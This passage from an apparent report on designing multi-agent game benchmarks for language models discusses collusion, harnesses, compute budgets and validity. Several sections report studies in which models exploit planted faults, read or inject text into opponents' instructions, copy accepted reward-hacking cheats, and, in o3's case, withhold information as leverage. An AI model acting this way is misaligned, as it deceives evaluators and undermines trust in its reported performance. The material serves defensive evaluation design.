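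An organiser can also count how often two agents challenge or vote against each other and compare this with how often they target other agents. In a game such as Agent Island, where making alliances is part of playing well, an unusually loyal pair isn't necessarily cheating. Loyalty is more suspicious when the same two models protect each other from the first round in game after game, even under new names, because this suggests that their alliance began before the game.

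### Tampering with the game or the opponent

In a multi-agent test, agents can exploit faults in the game's software, as they do in other benchmarks, but they can also interfere with each other. An agent might read an opponent's private instructions or plant text that the opponent mistakes for its own instructions.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) measured how often models do such things by deliberately adding faults to 21 text games. Because they knew where each fault was, their software could automatically record every use of it. Each model played runs of three games, keeping its memory between games.

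| Fault | Runs in which models used it, average of 12 models | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden file with the answer | 12.7% | 56.3% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| A bug in the game's code | 34.8% | 50% (Qwen3.6 Plus) |
| Access to the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 60% (GLM-5.1) |
| A way to insert text into the opponent's instructions | 3.8% | 31.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

A model's behaviour with one fault was a poor predictor of its behaviour with another. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden answer but used the bug in 28 percent of runs. In separate experiments with single-player games, models exploited faults more often as the games got harder. Explicitly prohibiting cheating reduced it but did not eliminate it.

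These results make a strong case for planting a few harmless traps in a real tournament, such as a file of the opponent's instructions. Nobody playing by the rules has a reason to open that file, so any access is a clear warning. A trap can't reveal a fault that the organiser doesn't know about, so sudden wins from losing positions, very short games and impossible scores are also worth investigating.

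The main defence is to isolate the agents, as coding benchmarks also must, so that they can send the game server only legal moves and messages. Messages are the difficult part because the test often measures persuasion. The harness can label every message with its sender, so that a player's text never looks like an announcement from the organiser, and the rules can ban impersonating the organiser. A model may still obey a cleverly worded message from an opponent. Whether the opponent's win is fair depends on whether the capability claim includes resistance to manipulation. Finding an opponent's blind spot through legal moves, as the program that beat KataGo did, is legitimate play.

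### How cheating spreads between agents

When agents can see what others have done, an exploit found by one can spread to the rest. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this with 20,111 agents. The agents got programming problems with one faulty automatic check that correct code could not pass. They could respond honestly, by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or cheat by writing code specifically to get past the check, which the instructions forbade.

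Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible checks would be accepted. When single agents got the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and when it was left out of the team instructions, only 4 of 68 team agents did.

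When the record showed that a team-mate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty check in all 84 cases. Vaid notes that another study found a different Claude model copying more than GPT-5.5, so the models' ranking may depend on the set-up.

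Marking a cheat as rejected did not reliably stop agents that saw it from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. A rejected cheat still shows how to get past the check. No honest solution could pass it, which made cheating unusually tempting. Cheating might spread more slowly in a game that agents can win honestly.

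Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82 percent copied one recorded as accepted. In another experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated on purpose. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

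Agents carried cheating over to new problems mainly through their own memory. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, even though that problem's record was empty. The rate was 32 percent among agents that had started with an empty record, and 39 percent when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Similarly, in Roth and colleagues' games, a model that kept its memory nearly always cheated again after cheating once.

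All of Vaid's tasks involved programming, and people planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Still, the results are a warning for tests in which agents share a history, such as a tournament that publishes its logs between rounds. One agent might exploit a bug in the tenth game, and others might copy the exploit in the eleventh. Their ratings would then depend partly on when they played and whose games they saw. The confidence intervals would also be too narrow, because they are calculated as if the games were independent.

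The organiser can start each episode with a fresh agent that has no access to other players' histories. If someone finds an exploit, the organiser should delete it from any shared record, fix the fault, and replay the games of every agent that could have seen it. This isn't fully possible in tests such as CodeClash, which measure how well agents learn from earlier rounds. Giving each model only its own history helps, but only partly. In one of Vaid's experiments, 72 of 84 agents copied a cheat that appeared to be their own earlier attempt.

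### A checklist of defences, cheapest first

The order is based on a judgement about typical costs. The estimate for changed rules assumes 400 games per version for the suspected model and 400 for a comparison pair, at Game Arena's average prices.

| Defence | Cost | What it counters | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define cheating, including whether lying and alliances are allowed | Almost none | Disputes after the event | Agents that ignore the rules |
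| Register every entry and publish every result | Almost none | Publishing only the best variant | Trials on a developer's own computers |
| Draw new names, seats and speaking orders for each game | Almost none | Recognition by name, favourable positions | Recognition by style or code words |
| Allow one model per company in each game | Almost none | Helpers, votes for relatives | Alliances between companies |
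| Start each episode with a fresh agent | Almost none | The spread of exploits | Exploits that agents find for themselves |
| Run all models in the same harness | Some engineering | Harnesses tuned to the game | Models trained in a similar harness |
| Isolate the game server and plant traps | Some engineering | Tampering | Unknown faults, persuasive messages |
| Recalculate the ranking without suspected helpers, and look for unusually loyal pairs | Staff time | Collusion | Alliances that look like normal play |
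| Rank only on games after a model's release | New games for each model | Lucky variants, swapped models | Real tuning to the test |
| Change the rules, opponents or scenario | About $900 in Bargaining, $13,000 in chess | Training that fits one game | Training on many variants |
| Write new private scenarios for the deciding run | Weeks of work, repeated each time | Training on the scenarios or their logs | Training on similar scenarios |

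## Separating capability from behaviour, computing budget and harness

The more capable model can lose even when nobody games the test. It may refuse to lie in a game that rewards lying, or keep looking for partners when only one player can win. It may compute for less time than its opponent or format its moves incorrectly. It may also have no reason to try, as could be the case in Agent Island.

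Liang's battle royale for OpenRouter, a company that sells access to AI models, is a simple example of why capability is hard to separate from behaviour. Grok 4.1 Fast won 13 of the 30 games, or 43 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 5. Claude kept proposing alliances and telling the other players where it was, which is a poor strategy when only the last survivor wins. Nobody tested whether it could have won more often by fighting.

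The demonstration was also small. If Grok and Claude had been equally likely to win each of those 18 games, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in ten. The models kept notes from one game to the next, so the games weren't independent.

### Ten models in five economic games

Mammadli and colleagues compared ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Besides Chicken and Colonel Blotto, the troop-dividing game, the models played three others:

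- In Cournot Duopoly, two firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises.
- In Stag Hunt, each player chooses between a small safe prize and a larger one that requires both players.
- In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid.

Every pair of models played a single round of each game 300 times, without communicating. Scores range from 0 (the worst possible result) to 100 (the best). The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

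| Model | Chicken | Blotto | Cournot | Stag Hunt | Vickrey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 3B | 87.5 | 50.6 | 26.0 | 74.3 | 74.3 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 69.6 | 50.5 | 7.8 | 65.6 | 73.7 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 87.3 | 50.4 | 13.2 | 72.9 | 69.4 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 86.4 | 48.5 | 18.4 | 73.0 | 72.0 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 84.2 | 50.3 | 20.0 | 72.7 | 71.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 82.2 | 49.7 | 35.2 | 56.1 | 72.5 |
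| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.1 | 49.8 | 40.4 | 64.5 | 71.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.9 | 50.4 | 48.9 | 75.7 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 72.0 | 49.6 | 23.2 | 74.7 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 83.7 | 50.3 | 42.0 | 77.2 | 71.4 |

The ranking changes a lot between games. Llama 3.3 70B came first in Cournot and second to last in Chicken. Granite 8B came last in Chicken because it tended to dare, which the smaller and larger Granite models did not.

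Habits also affect scores in Cournot. Suppose the price is $120 minus the total output, and production is free. Two firms that each produce 30 units earn $1,800 each. If one produces 45 instead, it earns $2,025 and its rival earns $1,350. If both compete hard and produce 40, they earn $1,600 each. A cooperative model therefore loses to an aggressive one, although two cooperative models do better than two aggressive ones. Mammadli and colleagues found that the Llama and Qwen models competed aggressively, while most Granite and Mistral models cooperated. This explains much of the Cournot column but not all of it, since Qwen3.5 9B scored only 23.2.

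The Vickrey auction is a cleaner test of ability, because bidding what the item is worth to you is the best strategy whatever the other player does. Granite 3B always did this and came first. Its half-point lead over Llama 3.3 70B is within the margin of error, but matching a model more than 20 times its size is still impressive.

Across all the games, the correlation between a model's size and its score was 0.37. It was 0.66 in Cournot, 0.24 in Blotto and 0.12 in Stag Hunt. With only ten models, the true overall correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8, so size could matter much more than these results suggest. The two largest models had the highest averages over the five games, although Granite 3B came third.

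Mammadli and colleagues also calculated how many runs a stable comparison needs. The smallest gap between two models that they could reliably detect is roughly

2.8 × √((ω² + 2σ²/*K*) / *M*),

where *K* is the number of runs against each opponent and *M* is the number of opponents the two models share. σ² is the variance from run to run, and ω² measures how much the gap between the models changes from one opponent to another. More runs reduce the effect of σ² but do nothing about ω². With the eight shared opponents in this pool, no number of runs could reliably detect a gap much smaller than ω.

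This helps explain why the share of model pairs that could be told apart stopped rising at around 150 runs. That figure applies only to some of the games. In Cournot, 20 runs put 95 percent of pairs in the same order as the full 300 did, while Blotto needed 200 runs to do the same. In some games, the differences between models were too small to detect even with 300 runs. Once extra runs stop helping, it's better to add opponents.

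The models were fairly small, and they couldn't persuade one another or react to earlier rounds. The results are good evidence that models' habits can determine how they rank, but not good evidence of how today's strongest models would rank.

### Unable or unwilling

Researchers can separate ability from willingness by having software take over part of the task. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of a model in a group and told them to maximise the group's revenue. Each task required four pieces of information, and other agents held most of them. Agents lost nothing by sending information, so the best policy was for each agent to ask for everything it needed and answer every request.

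In one variant, software answered all requests truthfully, so the models only had to ask for information and submit finished tasks. In another, software made all the requests, and the models had to decide whether to answer. The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of what perfect play achieves.

| Model | Normal version | Software answers requests | Software makes requests |
|---|---|---|---|
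| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 89.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 80.3% | 90.7% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 92.1% | 17.2% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 94.9% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8% | 14.4% | 30.1% |

When the other agents helped automatically, o3 did almost perfectly, so it clearly knew how to ask for information and use it, even though its normal score makes it look incapable of the task. GPT-4.1 mini did badly in every version, which suggests that it lacks the ability.

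Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 and o3-mini withheld information, but the evidence for o3-mini is weaker than it looks. It answered 95 percent of requests in the normal version, yet its score fell from 50 to 17 percent when software made the requests for it. Withholding alone doesn't explain why automating the requests would lower the score. Perhaps the many automatic requests confused the model.

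The evidence against o3 is stronger. About 39 percent of its private notes contained explicit talk of withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. A simulated bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece of information sent also nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to about 100, while slightly lowering Claude's.

In a competitive game, the equivalent experiment is to run the same match with a neutral prompt and with one that says that only winning matters and bluffing is allowed. If a model's win rate jumps with the second prompt, its usual behaviour was making it lose games. The prompt should state the goal but not the strategy. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that agents told to maximise their own gains still tended to cooperate, but that most could follow an instruction to play the best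 response to their opponent. The paper points out that such an instruction removes most of the strategic thinking the agents would otherwise have to do.

If the win rate doesn't change, the model may lack the ability, or its training may outweigh the prompt. Testing the component skills separately can help here. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using measurements that contained random errors. They first tested how accurately each model could estimate a block's height when that was its only job. From this they calculated the score the model could achieve on the full task, and compared it with the actual score:

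(actual − random) / (achievable − random).

A model that used its skills fully would score 1, and one that did no better than chance would score 0. Suppose a model's separate skills imply that it could earn $60 in a negotiation, but it earns $40, while a random agent earns $10. The model earns $30 more than the random agent, out of a possible $50, so its score is 0.6.

Every model took fewer measurements per block when the measuring was part of a larger task. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed well below what its skills allowed. The models date from early 2025, so the exact results are out of date. The method also assumes that a model knows how to combine the skills. In a game, the achievable score depends on the opponents, so an organiser would have to estimate it by simulating play against the same pool.

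### Equal budgets and curves

A model that writes more text before answering uses more computation and usually does better. *More compute, more capability*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measured this effect on cybersecurity tasks using a time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

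Newer models generally gained more from the larger budget, so a tight limit can hide differences between models. The estimated pace of progress was about 60 percent faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI therefore recommends reporting a curve of scores against budget. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the final score understates what the model can do.

How much a model gains from a larger token budget depends on the task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models the same harness and far more tokens than usual. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on a set of hard maths problems, but going beyond the usual limit added only 0.3 points on medical conversations. These figures probably don't carry over directly to games, because the models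 could submit up to 999 answers and got credit if any was right, whereas a chess player can't take back a move.

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a four-in-a-row tournament with 27 entrants. Two of the entrants were the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, at medium and high reasoning effort. The high-effort version considered more moves and won more often.

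Giving every model the same effort setting doesn't give them the same computing budget. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) tested two models at noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent.

| Model | Effort | Tokens per move | Optimal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | Low | 1,055 | 73.1% |
| GPT-5 nano | Medium | 3,527 | 84.3% |
| GPT-5 nano | High | 7,248 | 88.0% |
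| GPT-5 mini | Low | 351 | 75.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | Medium | 763 | 88.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | High | 1,899 | 92.2% |

At low effort, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano look about equally good, but GPT-5 nano used three times as many tokens. With a budget of roughly 1,000 tokens per move, GPT-5 mini would be ahead by about 16 points.

Equal token use doesn't mean equal cost either, since companies charge different prices. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames*, ran 480 three-player matches of modern board games and identified the options that no other option matched on the same or a smaller budget. GPT-5.6 Luna was among them in all ten games when the budget was in dollars, but in only three when it was in tokens. Kimi K2.7 Code was among them in six games by tokens and in none by dollars. Someone paying for a model needs the dollar comparison, while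 the token comparison is more useful for studying how efficiently models reason.

More computation doesn't always help. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) cites a large comparison of agents in which higher effort lowered accuracy in most runs. More computation can also change what a model tries to do. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), the older model GPT-4o cooperated 96 percent of the time in a game where players contribute to a shared fund. When the researchers made it reason through 15 steps first, the rate fell to 33 percent. A higher score at a larger budget can therefore come from a more selfish strategy or from better play.

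### A common harness beside each developer's own

A model's harness can matter as much as the model. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3.8-Max played the board game Splendor with two harnesses: OpenCode, which works with many models, and Qwen Code, which comes from the model's own developer. With the same starting positions and opponents, Qwen finished ahead of 4 of 12 opponents (33 percent) with OpenCode and 11 of 12 (92 percent) with Qwen Code. The difference is large, but each figure comes from only six matches.

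A model doesn't always do best with its developer's own harness. In the main tournament, GPT-5.6 Sol did equally well with OpenAI's Codex and with OpenCode, finishing ahead of about 75 percent of its opponents with each. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) tested 66 combinations of model and harness on three benchmarks for computer tasks. Claude did best with Anthropic's harness on two of the benchmarks, but GPT didn't do best with OpenAI's on any of the three.

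It is less clear how often the harness changes a ranking. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists large effects in programming tests, including scores of 45.9 and 55.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 with two harnesses. But in *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code ranked in the same order with all three harness arrangements. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a comparison in which one model's scores varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses, while the scores of twelve models in the same harness varied by 16.8 points. A harness is therefore unlikely to make a weak model look like a leading one, but it can easily reorder models with similar scores.

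Organisers can test whether the harness affects the ranking by running every model twice, once in a common harness and once in its developer's own. The common harness makes the conditions equal, although it may suit some models better than others. The developer's harness shows how well the model does with tools that suit it. If the models rank in the same order in both, the claim that one is better than another is much better supported. *What Does a Harness Buy?* adds a useful control, which is to rerun a model in the same harness with nothing changed. If the score changes as much as it did between harnesses, the harness may have had no effect.

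### Invalid moves and misunderstood rules

A model can also choose a good move and fail to submit it properly. *LLM CHESS* (2025) found that 54 of 76 models had games that ended abnormally. Most of these failures came from responses the software couldn't interpret, rather than from illegal chess moves. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), which tests models at Chinese chess, Qwen 3.7 Max won more often than most models when it could see the board, but lost 25.5 percent of those games through invalid or missing moves. When the test restricted what models could see, that share fell to 3.4 percent for Qwen 3.7 Max and rose from 1.1 to 93.8 percent for Mistral Large 3.

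The logs should therefore record every rejected response and the reason for it. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues released a log of every action in Game Arena, where a model gets some chances to reconsider an illegal move. With such a log, an organiser can calculate the results with and without forfeited games. A model that wins 45 percent of all its games but forfeits 25 percent wins 60 percent of those it finishes. The 60 percent figure may overstate the model's ability, because models may make more invalid moves in difficult positions that they would have lost anyway.

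Logs can also rule out formatting as the explanation for a poor result. In *Alpha-Kitten*, Qwen3-30B made no illegal moves but won exactly half of its games against an opponent that played at random. Its prompt explained the rule behind the game's strongest tactic, but the model used that tactic in only 0.6 percent of its attacks, compared with 31.9 percent for agents trained on the game.

Someone also has to read the transcripts for refusals, because in a table of results a refusal would look like an ordinary failure, as would faulty tool use. AISI's post *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a check of 6,390 transcripts that found both.

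An organiser can check whether a model understands the payoffs by adding a game with an obvious answer. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) uses the harmony game, in which cooperating is each player's best choice whatever the other does. The reasoning models tested always cooperated, but the older models without built-in reasoning did not always do so. If a model defects in the harmony game, its defections in the Prisoner's Dilemma may reflect a misunderstanding rather than a selfish strategy.

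### Changing several conditions together

The effects of instructions, budgets and harnesses can depend on one another. For example, a larger budget might help only when a model is instructed to try to win. Testing two versions of each requires eight combinations. Playing 190 games per combination is enough to detect a 60 percent win rate reliably. That makes 1,520 games, which would cost about $850 in Bargaining at Game Arena's average prices. The larger budgets would raise the cost, and detecting small differences between combinations would take more games.

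An organiser who can't run all eight versions can start with the normal conditions and change one thing at a time. This takes only four versions, but the organiser would miss a model that improves only when both its instructions and its budget change.

### Behaviour as the thing to measure

Some people would say that these experiments remove information users need. A company that uses a model to negotiate gets its behaviour as well as its capability. If the model gives in too easily under ordinary instructions, it doesn't help the company much that a special prompt would have made it tougher. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue for evaluating the model and harness together, because that is what people use.

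*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) argues that models from different companies may become interchangeable in competitive settings, such as auctions, but still produce very different results in negotiations and joint ventures. Tests of capability alone would then miss the difference that matters most. Liang similarly argues that Grok is better at winning the battle royale, but that Claude's attempts to make friends are what people would want from a model in most jobs.

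This is a good argument for measuring behaviour, but only if the test resembles the situation in which people will use the model. A model's willingness to form alliances in a shooting game is weak evidence of how it will treat suppliers. Behaviour can also change with details that a tournament holds fixed. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), one Qwen model followed banking rules most often of all the models tested when a reviewer checked its work, and least often when it had to search for the rules. The differences between models next to each other in the ranking were small enough to be due to chance, but the model's change in rank is a reason not to treat behaviour in one set-up as a fixed trait.

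Users can also change the instructions and the budget, and people who assess risks need to know what a model could do if someone tried to get the most out of it. The organiser can therefore publish two results, one under ordinary conditions and one with strong instructions to win and a large budget. Suppose two models each win 40 percent of their negotiations under ordinary conditions, but one wins 60 percent when its prompt says only the price matters. A buyer who wants a tough negotiator should choose that model and use that prompt, while a buyer who plans to keep the ordinary prompt has no reason to prefer either model.

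## Checking rankings against other measures and over time

A tournament can treat every model fairly and still measure the wrong thing. If model A beats model B in a bargaining game, A may be the better bargainer, or it may only be better at keeping track of a long conversation. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. An organiser can check it with three questions:

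1. Does the ranking agree with other tests of the same ability?
2. Does it agree less with tests of other abilities?
3. Does it predict how well models perform outside the game?

The second question is necessary because models that do well on one test tend to do well on most others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks using rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A correlation of 0.7 between two bargaining tests is therefore weak evidence that either one measures bargaining, since a bargaining test and a maths test might correlate just as strongly.

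### Eleven models in Agent Island and Game Arena

Eleven models have ratings in both Agent Island, where players form alliances and vote, and Game Arena, where most games are for two players. The table ranks these models only against one another.

| Model | Agent Island strength | Place | Game Arena rating | Place | Places gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.64 | 1 | 283.6 | 1 | 0 |
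| GPT-5.2 | 3.10 | 2 | 176.8 | 5 | −3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.52 | 3 | 208.1 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.07 | 4 | 122.4 | 8 | −4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.88 | 5 | 146.9 | 7 | −2 |
| o3 | 1.50 | 6 | 164.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.42 | 7 | 100.3 | 9 | −2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.13 | 8 | 227.5 | 2 | +6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.89 | 9 | 94.9 | 10 | −1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.65 | 10 | 81.4 | 11 | −1 |
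| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.44 | 11 | 177.6 | 4 | +7 |

The squares of the numbers in the last column add up to 120, so the rank correlation is

1 − (6 × 120) / (11 × (11² − 1)) ≈ 0.45.

With only eleven models, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.8. Two unrelated rankings of eleven models would correlate at least this strongly, positively or negatively, about one time in six.

The two Gemini models account for most of the disagreement. In Game Arena, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash are less than one point apart, so they should split their games about evenly, but in Agent Island, GPT-5.2 should win 88 percent of the games that either of them wins. Without the Gemini models, the correlation between the two rankings rises to 0.92. That figure overstates the agreement, because dropping the two worst-fitting models after seeing the results would raise almost any correlation.

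Luck in Agent Island probably isn't the main reason for the gap. Gemini 3 Flash played only 55 games there, but even at the top of its credible interval, 0.96, it would rank only ninth. Gemini 3.1 Pro would rank sixth at the top of its interval.

Noise limits how well two tests can agree. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the shares of the variation in each test's scores that aren't noise, the highest correlation to expect is √(*r*₁ × *r*₂). The intervals that Murphy published for Agent Island suggest a share of roughly 0.86, and those that Plomecka and colleagues published for Game Arena suggest a share of nearly 1. The two tests should therefore correlate at about 0.9 if they measure exactly the same ability.

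So Agent Island and Game Arena probably don't measure a single shared ability. But the interval is wide enough to include both zero correlation and 0.68, the typical correlation between benchmarks in different categories.

The Gemini models may do better in Game Arena for several reasons. Half of its games are board games with no hidden information, while Agent Island rewards persuasion. Google's models may also have gained less in Agent Island from jurors favoring models from their own company, since they filled only about 11 percent of the seats, around half of OpenAI's share. The harnesses also differ, and Google's staff built the one in Game Arena, which could unintentionally suit Gemini models. Game Arena's separate ratings for each game could help narrow this down. If the Gemini models do well in the board games but badly in Bargaining and Word Association, a difference in skills would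 be the most likely explanation.

### Telling one ability from another

Plomecka and colleagues tried to identify which abilities each of their games requires. They asked 15 AI researchers who had not co-written the paper to score the games from 0 to 5 on six abilities, including planning, language and reasoning about what others think. Raters skipped games they didn't know, so some games got only three scores. For each ability, a model's profile gives more weight to the games that the raters thought demanded it most.

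The profiles can show differences between models with similar overall ratings. In the first version of the ranking, Claude Opus 5 was rated 247.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol was rated 243.3. Opus won 54 of their 68 non-chess board games, while Sol won 118 of their 200 poker episodes.

Those results suggest two different abilities, but they may partly reflect how long each model reasons in each kind of game. In the board games where Opus did better, it used 1.7 to 2.9 times as many reasoning tokens per turn as Sol. In poker and Bargaining, where Sol did better, Sol used just over twice as many as Opus. Rerunning the matches with equal token budgets would help settle this.

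The scores for a single ability also have to agree with outside tests of that ability. *AI GameStore* (2026) compares seven models' scores in games made for people with their scores on related benchmarks. The correlations range from 0.66, for learning how a game's world works, to 0.90, for physical reasoning. The overall game ranking correlates even more strongly, at 0.94, with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a measure of general capability, so general ability could explain most of the agreement. Ruling that out would require showing that physical reasoning scores in games agree better with a physical reasoning benchmark than with, for example, a memory benchmark. Seven models are too few to show this, because a correlation of 0.82 among seven models has a confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.97.

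### Comparing games with a general index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one estimate of a model's general ability. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that gives the expected score at each level of ability. The curves can differ in difficulty and steepness, so the index can compare models scored on different sets of benchmarks, as long as the sets overlap enough. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

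The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) leaves out Elo-style ratings because it needs scores between 0 and 1. Game ratings therefore don't influence it, which makes it a useful outside check on them. But a game ranking that disagrees with ECI isn't necessarily wrong, because a developer can raise a model's ECI by tuning it to popular benchmarks, and a model that is excellent at one specialised task can get a low ECI.

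Most published comparisons involve single-player games or predictions about simulated worlds, rather than models playing one another. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) compares game scores with 20 established benchmarks and reports that scores on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, correlate strongly with maths and coding tests. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) has models forecast events in simulated worlds. All nine of its accuracy measures correlated positively with ECI across 24 models, and a combination of the nine correlated more strongly than any single measure, partly because combining scores cancels out noise. Changing the prompt still moved individual models by up to 13 places. A test's scores can therefore correlate with ECI across many models even when the rank of any particular model is unreliable.

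### Predicting performance outside the game

An earlier version of the same benchmark, also called *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), comes closer to answering the third question. It compares 30 models' forecasting accuracy on questions about simulated worlds with their accuracy on real-world questions, and the two rankings agree significantly.

*CivWorldBench* (2026) reports a similar comparison for forecasts about multi-agent worlds. Across ten models, its forecasting score correlated at 0.73 with results from outside forecasting tests. One of those tests covered only four of the models. Four models can be ranked in only 24 orders, so even perfect agreement would have had a p-value of 0.083, above the usual limit of 0.05. Before collecting data, an organiser should check that a comparison includes enough models to reach significance.

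These results are encouraging, but they concern models that predict what agents will do, and a model that predicts a negotiation well may still negotiate badly. There seems to be no comparable evidence linking Agent Island or Game Arena ratings to performance at work.

A study of that link would also need to check whether the game adds anything to a general index. Suppose a bargaining rating has a correlation of 0.6 with the savings that models achieve as real purchasing agents, while ECI has a correlation of 0.7 with both. The correlation that remains after allowing for ECI is

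(0.6 − 0.7 × 0.7) / √((1 − 0.7²) × (1 − 0.7²)) ≈ 0.22.

General ability would then explain most of the bargaining test's apparent success, and a buyer could get nearly as good a prediction by looking up ECI. The organiser should also publish the predictions before the purchasing results come in, since they could otherwise easily pick whichever game happened to fit.

### Why a rating can't show progress by itself

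Because a rating only compares a model with the others in its pool, the ratings would stay the same if every model improved equally.

Fixed reference players solve this problem. Suppose one year's best model wins 24 percent of its games against a particular chess program, and the next year's best model wins 50 percent against the same program on the same settings. The leading model has improved by about 200 Elo points, regardless of how other models changed. Questions in ordinary benchmarks serve the same purpose for ECI because they also stay the same, so Epoch AI can report that the leading ECI value has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024.

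A program or an open-weight model is a stronger anchor than Game Arena's 15 unchanged models, because an organiser can store it with its harness and run it again years later.

Agent Island rankings are harder to anchor to a fixed standard than chess rankings, because the fixed opponents must be able to form alliances, which a chess program can't do. An organiser could seat each new model with the same six open-weight models every year. Win rates would then be comparable over time, but they would measure success against increasingly outdated models, and a developer could learn how to win those models' votes. The organiser would still need ordinary games among current models to see how they perform against one another.

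Reference players should also span a range of strengths. A game gives the most information about a rating when both sides are equally likely to win. If the player under test wins only 7 percent of the time, each game provides about a quarter as much. When models become too strong for the old references, the organiser can add stronger ones and have them play the old ones to connect the scales. Each connection adds error, though. If the error is typically 15 points per connection, it will be about 30 points after four.

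### StarSkirmish

*StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) uses fixed opponents written by people. Ten language models each had five one-hour attempts to write a program, or bot, that plays the strategy game StarCraft. During each attempt, the model could play practice games and study what went wrong.

In the September version, all 50 of these bots played one another, as well as nine competitive human-written bots and three simple demonstration bots. McPheeters fitted Elo ratings to all the games, then converted them into expected win rates against the twelve reference bots. On the final scale, the weakest demonstration bot scored 0 and the strongest human-written bot, Stardust, scored 100. The reference bots gave the scale a clear meaning, but games between language models' bots still affected the ratings, so adding new models could have changed the ratings of older ones.

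The October version, which McPheeters (2026) describes in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, removed those games. Each bot now plays only ten competitive human-written bots and the three demonstration bots, with 18 games against each. That makes 1,170 games per model, and a model's score is its average win rate. Adding a new model doesn't require replaying the other models' games and can't change their scores.

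GPT-6 Astra came first in October, ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 were almost tied behind them, with scores between 37 and 39. Even GPT-6 Astra won only 7 percent of its games against the three strongest human-written bots, or about 19 out of 270, which puts it about 450 Elo points behind them.

The test is far from saturated. But the 7 percent figure applies to one hour of work, and a model might write a much better bot with more time.

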